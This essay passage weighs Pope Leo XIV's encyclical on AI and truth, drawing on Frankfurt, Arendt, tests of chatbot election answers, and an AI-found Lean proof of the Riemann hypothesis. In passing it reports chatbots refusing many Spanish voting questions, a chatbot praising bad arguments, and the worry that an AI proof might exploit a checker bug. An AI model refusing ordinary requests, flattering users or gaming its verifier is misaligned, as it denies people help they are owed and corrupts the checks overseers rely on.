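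*ChatGPT Is Bullshit* (2024), by the philosophers Michael Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, applies Frankfurt's term to chatbots, arguing that a language model is designed to produce text that looks right. That description is fair for a model trained only to predict the next word. It is less fair when developers reward correct answers, and least fair when they reward a model only if separate software accepts its proof.

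Frankfurt's essay may apply better to users. He observed that people can't avoid bullshit when they have to talk about things they know nothing about. Suppose a town councillor posts a chatbot's paragraph on water prices without checking the figures. He hasn't lied, and the figures may be right, but he has asserted them with no idea whether they are. Frankfurt thought that people who do this too often can lose the habit of attending to how things are. If so, simulated knowledge could change someone's relationship with truth directly, without bubbles or violence. But Frankfurt offered no evidence that people lose the habit this way, and the trials of AI and skill didn't test it.

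In paragraph 134 of *Magnifica humanitas*, Leo quotes the political thinker Hannah Arendt's view that the ideal subjects of totalitarian rule are people who no longer distinguish fact from fiction, or true from false. Arendt linked fact and fiction to "the reality of experience" and true and false to "the standards of thought". A deepfake damages people's grasp of the facts, and a chatbot that praises a bad argument damages their standards for judging arguments.

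Just before the sentence Leo quotes from *The Origins of Totalitarianism*, Arendt says that the preparation for totalitarian rule has succeeded when people have lost contact with one another and with the reality around them. This is close to premises 4 and 5, and would have supported his argument better than the line he chose. But Arendt was explaining how terror, ideology and isolation work on people. Leo's claim in the same paragraph, that indifference to truth leads "slowly but surely" to totalitarianism, is not hers, and plenty of democracies have survived with many indifferent citizens.

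Hannah Arendt's essay "Truth and Politics" (1967) is more useful for premise 7. She argues that when lies systematically replace facts, people lose the sense by which they find their bearings in the world, rather than coming to believe the lies. She also thought facts were more fragile than theorems. Mathematicians could in time rediscover Euclid's results if every copy of his work were destroyed, but nobody can work out from first principles who won an election after the ballots have burned.

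### Someone who is almost always right

Imagine Solange, a shopkeeper in Douala who asks an AI assistant about everything, from her tax return to rumours about the president. Its answers are right 99 times out of 100, and she never asks why. Her brother Henri reads two newspapers, argues with the customers and is right 85 times out of 100.

Solange has far fewer false beliefs than Henri. She isn't indifferent to truth, since she asks in order to get the right answer. But she can't identify the one answer in a hundred that is wrong, and she can't explain the other ninety-nine to Henri when he disagrees. In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates says that a traveller with a correct opinion about the road to Larissa will get there just as well as one who knows the way. He adds that correct opinions run away unless reasoning ties them down. If the company behind the assistant changed its model overnight, Solange's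 opinions would change too, even though the evidence was the same.

Everybody relies on some things they don't understand. Few patients know why their medicine works, but they usually have reasons to trust their doctor, who had to pass examinations, can lose her licence and might be contradicted by a colleague. Solange could have similar reasons to trust her assistant, such as published tests of it or a second assistant that sometimes disagrees with it. Her reliance on AI is wrong only because she would rely on it just as much if it got worse.

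### How often chatbots are wrong

Solange's assistant is better than the ones voters used in 2026. Before the American midterm elections in November, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven chatbots and AI search tools, using questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that 13.9% of the October answers about how to vote were outdated or wrong on a stated fact, and that 5.9% could have made someone miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. Across all the questions, which also covered candidates and policies, 5.1% of answers contained a clear factual error.

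Errors depended more on the chatbot than on the question. Claude and Copilot, two of the seven chatbots, made three-quarters of the clear errors. About a third of Claude's answers on voting were wrong or outdated, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. The chatbots refused, returned an error message or gave no answer to 32% of the voting questions in Spanish, compared with 14% of the same questions in English.

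Other tests gave very different figures because they set different tasks:

- Schaul and Duncan (2026), in *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, describe how the Washington Post had six chatbots list the races and candidates for addresses in every American county. The chatbots failed to say which congressional district an address was in 48% of the time. One guide included a Missouri Senate race that didn't exist.
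- Nix (2026), in *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help*, reported in September that a study had found nearly a third of chatbots' voting answers incomplete or outdated. Counting incomplete answers makes the figure higher.
- In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), chatbots correctly debunked false stories about three-quarters of the time. Caulfield, one of the specialists quoted, said a teacher whose students did that well with a search engine would be "ecstatic".
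- Forum AI's researchers scored chatbots on the news. According to *The Chatbots Reply to Their Critics*, accuracy ranged from 91.1% for ChatGPT to 57.1% for Grok.

Errors seem to be becoming less common. In 2024, testers in Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* rated about half of the AI models' answers as inaccurate, including a claim that Californians could vote by text message. The political scientist Yamil Velez told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that a year earlier he would have advised voters to use an ordinary internet search instead, but that the tools were becoming more accurate. He also pointed out that few voters would otherwise spend hours researching the candidates. These sources differ too much in method to show how fast accuracy is improving. The academics cited in Hsu's *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* said it was too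 early to draw definite conclusions about accuracy or bias.

One kind of error in the voter guides fits Leo's argument unusually well. Schaul and Duncan found that chatbots often went wrong because they cited websites with incorrect information, and that these sites also appeared to have been produced with help from AI. This is a self-referential circuit, in which an AI system uses another system's mistake as a source. A voter who looked up the citation would find that it confirmed the wrong answer.

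### Why fewer errors would not answer Leo

Suppose an assistant gives false answers 14% of the time, and its users check half of its answers and catch every error in those. They will believe a falsehood 7% of the time. If the error rate then falls to 1% and users stop checking, they will believe a falsehood only 1% of the time. That is a sevenfold improvement, but they have also given up the habit that would have protected them if the assistant got worse.

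They may have been reasonable to stop checking, since it takes time and almost never finds anything. It is also hard to stay alert for rare errors. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search cluttered images for a target, much as airport staff search X-rays of luggage. People missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one in a hundred did.

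Asking several people can also be more reliable than asking one more accurate source. If Solange asks three friends a yes-or-no question, and each is independently wrong 10% of the time, the majority will be wrong only 2.8% of the time. An assistant that is wrong 5% of the time is more accurate than any one friend but less accurate than the majority, so replacing her friends with it would increase her errors. This argument for seeking truth together stops working once the assistant is wrong only 1% of the time. Leo then needs a reason to value the shared search that doesn't depend on its results.

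Technology companies mostly treat the problem as one of error. OpenAI and Anthropic have both promoted partnerships that supply their chatbots with trusted election information, but Schaul and Duncan found that the chatbots still made significant mistakes. Leo would not be satisfied even if the chatbots got every fact right. In paragraph 107 of the encyclical, he objects that making AI more moral is not enough if only a few people decide what counts as moral. The same argument applies to accuracy. If one company's model answered every factual question correctly, the public would depend on that company to keep it accurate and would gradually lose the means to notice if it didn't.

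A developer could fairly reply that people already depend on a few newspapers and search engines, and that a voter who needs to know today when the polls close is better off with the right answer than with a good relationship to truth. Leo can agree about the voter, because his claim is about what happens when people treat every question as if they only needed the right answer.

### Truth as something received

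The Catholic account of truth explains why Leo cares about more than results. Thomas Aquinas defined truth as a match between the mind and the thing it thinks about, so people discover truth and can't invent it. Leo restated this four days after Yaoundé, when he opened a university campus in Equatorial Guinea. He said that truth is "not fabricated, not manipulated nor possessed like a trophy", and that people welcome it, seek it with humility and serve it (Leo XIV, 2026, *Meeting with the World of Culture*).

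In that speech, Leo rejects the idea that faith fears intelligence. He reads the forbidden tree in Genesis as a warning about what people do with knowledge. He says the problem is an intelligence that stops trying to correspond to reality and twists it for its own purposes. Knowledge then becomes a possession instead of an opening. By this standard, Solange is less at fault than someone who uses a chatbot to collect arguments for what they already want to believe, even if all the arguments are accurate.

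In Yaoundé, Leo quotes Benedict XVI's wordplay on *logos* and *dia-logos*, which adds that people share truth. Benedict wrote in his 2009 encyclical that truth *creates* dialogue, because it lets people move beyond their private opinions and cultural limits. On this view, two people can talk seriously about whether the count was honest because there is a fact about it that neither of them controls. If so, losing the habit of dialogue may be more a symptom of a damaged relationship with truth than its cause. Leo's premises run the other way, beginning with lost dialogue and ending with the damaged relationship with truth. Both could be right, since people who no longer expect a common answer have less reason to talk, and talking less makes them less likely to find one.

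### Truth as a common good

Leo gives a fuller account of truth in paragraphs 131 to 138 of his encyclical, where he calls it "a common good". He accepts that disinformation is older than AI but calls AI a "powerful amplifier" of it. He says that establishing facts requires verification, comparison of sources and responsible argument, as well as bonds of trust and shared practices. He denies that truthful information comes from "centralized or automated control", so he is not asking for a government or company to decide what is true.

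A non-believer can read "common good" much as an economist would. Everyone benefits when a society's facts are reliable, including people who never check any. Each person is tempted to leave the checking to others, and if everybody does, nobody notices errors. This explains how a good relationship with truth could decline without anyone becoming wicked or stupid. It also fits the remedies in paragraph 137, which include public rules on how platforms select content, support for serious journalism and forums for debate, and universities that teach people to verify facts. These go well beyond the education Leo recommended in Yaoundé.

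Paragraph 133 is harder for outsiders to accept. Leo moves there from factual truth to moral truth, and argues that when people no longer recognize truths that "precede us", the powerful can impose whatever they want others to accept. He quotes Francis saying that murder is wrong because of a deeper conviction and not just because the law punishes it. But no procedure can settle the morality of war or divorce the way counting ballots in front of witnesses can settle who won an election. Many people who are scrupulous about facts disagree with the Church about morals, and they would object to having that disagreement treated as indifference to truth.

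In paragraph 138, Leo admits that Christian communities have not always been honest about facts, and he speaks of the shame of painful truths about members of the Church. He credits journalists with a crucial role in exposing abuse and says the Church must not wait for others to force it to face the truth.

This admission is to his credit, but it also complicates his argument. Church officials who concealed abuse encountered real people, and many of them must have known the facts. They belonged to an institution that had taught love of truth for centuries. Often, survivors, reporters and courts outside the officials' control had to expose what had happened. The case therefore supports Leo's call for independent journalism and his claim that truth is not the property of the powerful, but it gives less support to the hope that well-formed consciences will be enough.

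### A correct proof that people don't yet understand

Mathematics is a hard test of Leo's view of AI, because a machine has found mathematical truth that people had long sought. The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is about how far the number of primes strays from a smooth estimate. Up to a trillion, the estimate gives 37,607,950,281 primes, about 38,000 too many. If the hypothesis is true, the estimate can't be off by more than about 1.1 million there, and a similar limit holds however far one counts.

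On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's AI, Claude. He had steered the early work, but by his own account Claude went far ahead of him near the end. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks each step of an argument, and it had no accompanying paper for people to read.

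Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, sets out four questions that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had posted eight days earlier for judging an AI-written Lean proof:

1. Does the formal statement mean what mathematicians mean by the theorem?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove that statement and not a different one?
4. Does it exploit a bug in Lean itself?

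The communities that maintain the Lean language and Mathlib, its main library of mathematics, certified the proof the next day. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo ran his own checks and reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 files compiled and that the theorems rested only on Lean's three standard axioms. A second, independently written checker found no errors in the nearly 1.5 million declarations that the theorems depend on. Rubinstein published his scripts so that anyone can repeat the work.

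The proof is correct, and people know something they did not know before. Leo wrote in paragraph 99 of the encyclical that AI systems "merely imitate certain functions of human intelligence" and do not understand what they produce. The proof shows that "merely" is the wrong word for mathematics, because an imitation of proving that ends in a valid proof is proving. It doesn't show that Claude understands anything. Leo had qualified this somewhat in paragraph 98, where he wrote that any statement about AI risks quickly becoming outdated.

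Human understanding did not keep pace. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked that day's AI-assisted results by how "digested" they were, and the Riemann proof came last. According to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge first said that a written version would exceed 250,000 pages, then said that this was a joke and the real figure was 60,000. People then used AI to help them catch up. By 22 November, Rubinstein had drafted a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems. It reduces the proof's main inequality to thirteen simpler claims but doesn't yet prove any of them outright. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a Lean version of only 76,000 lines, which also passed every check.

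In September, after OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem in fluid dynamics, the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede (2026) asked in *After Math* whether AI might "solve" mathematics, as many people say it has solved chess. In their later *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, they argue that the Riemann proof still lacks something essential, because people must be able to grasp a proof and share it. An ordinary proof lets a mathematician, in principle, check a theorem without taking anyone's word for it, but someone who can't follow the Lean code has to trust the software and the people who ran it.

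"Empty" goes too far, because a theorem is useful to other mathematicians as soon as they know it is true, and human proofs also require a great deal of trust. On the day Alpöge released his code, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI. Torres reports that within about eight hours several people had used AI models to find problems in it. Masullo's proof had apparent flaws even though people could read it, and the proof they couldn't read was sound.

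Still, De Toffoli and Duede have identified a real loss, which mathematicians felt long before chatbots existed. When Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove the four-colour theorem in 1976, many of their colleagues were dissatisfied. William Thurston later wrote that these colleagues had little doubt that the theorem was true, but wanted to understand why.

Mathematicians can now explain in detail why they should believe the Riemann hypothesis, but not yet why it is true. Solange can do neither with her assistant's answers. The mathematicians are in a much better position because they built a procedure for trusting the machine, made it public and repeated it independently. This closely matches Leo's description of how people establish facts through verification, comparison of sources and shared practices. In this case, at least, AI did not weaken experts' relationship with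 truth. When it gave them an answer they couldn't understand, they worked hard to understand it.

Election results and news reports have no equivalent of Lean. A formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis is short enough for an expert to read, and software can check the proof. Establishing whether a minister took a bribe depends on witnesses and records, which is why Arendt thought facts so fragile. Solange also lacks a number theorist's training and time. The proof shows how people who have spent decades learning to ask why can have a good relationship with a superhuman source, but it would be optimistic to expect the same of everyone who uses a chatbot.

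### Secular versions of premise 7

Two mathematicians have reached conclusions similar to Leo's without drawing on his theology or mentioning the encyclical. Both treat truth as something people owe one another in a form they can use. Huiberts (2026), in *This is normal bad work*, argues that anyone who proves a theorem has a responsibility to explain it and to say which ideas are new. She accuses OpenAI of neglecting this when it spread 372 results over 719 documents without proper credit. Tao (2026), in *An experimental AI-math challenge*, invited readers to use AI to *enhance* human understanding of mathematics, not to replace it.

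A sceptic may say that this is only professional etiquette, and that premise 7 makes sense only if one shares Leo's beliefs that truth comes before us, that it is ultimately a person, Jesus Christ, and that God speaks to people in their conscience. If there is no such truth, there may be nothing to have a relationship with.

The American philosopher Richard Rorty would have welcomed part of this objection. He thought it pointless to aim at truth beyond beliefs that we can justify to other people, and he wanted societies to protect free discussion instead. Leo describes truth as something we receive and also search for together. Rorty rejects only the idea that we receive it, so he would still have had his own reasons to worry about people who no longer justify their beliefs to anyone.

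The British philosopher Bernard Williams offers a secular version that keeps more of the idea. In *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002), he imagines a simple society whose members have to pool what they know, because someone up a tree can see an animal that those on the ground can't. They need one another to be accurate, which means taking trouble to get things right, and sincere, which means saying what they believe. Williams argues that these virtues can't survive if people value them only when they are useful, since nobody can rely on a lookout who is honest only when it suits him. On this account, people's "relationship with truth" is how much trouble they take to find out what is true and how honest they are with others about it.

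The objection can also come from inside the Church. In Yaoundé, Leo XIV quoted Newman's line that all true principles "run over with God". If that is right, a theorem Claude found is as much God's truth as one a monk found, and a believer should receive it with the same gratitude. The speech also quotes Francis, who says that faith keeps research from being "satisfied with its own formulae". A theologian could use this to welcome the Riemann proof and insist that mathematicians go on to understand it.

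Parts of Leo's account depend on its metaphysics. Paragraph 133 assumes that there are moral truths people didn't create. An atheist can accept this, but someone who thinks people create morality can't. A secular reader also has no guarantee that everybody desires truth by nature, so the transformation Leo describes could go further than he thinks possible. And without the claim that only beings with a soul and a conscience can seek truth, it is an open question whether an AI could one day be a partner in the search and not just a tool.

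Researchers could test the part of Leo's argument that survives. They could give people an assistant that is almost always right about harmless subjects, let them use it for some months, and then make it less accurate without telling them when. Users who noticed and began to check its answers would still have a good relationship with truth, however much they had relied on it. If most users carried on as before, Leo's fear would be justified, even though they had been right about nearly everything until then.
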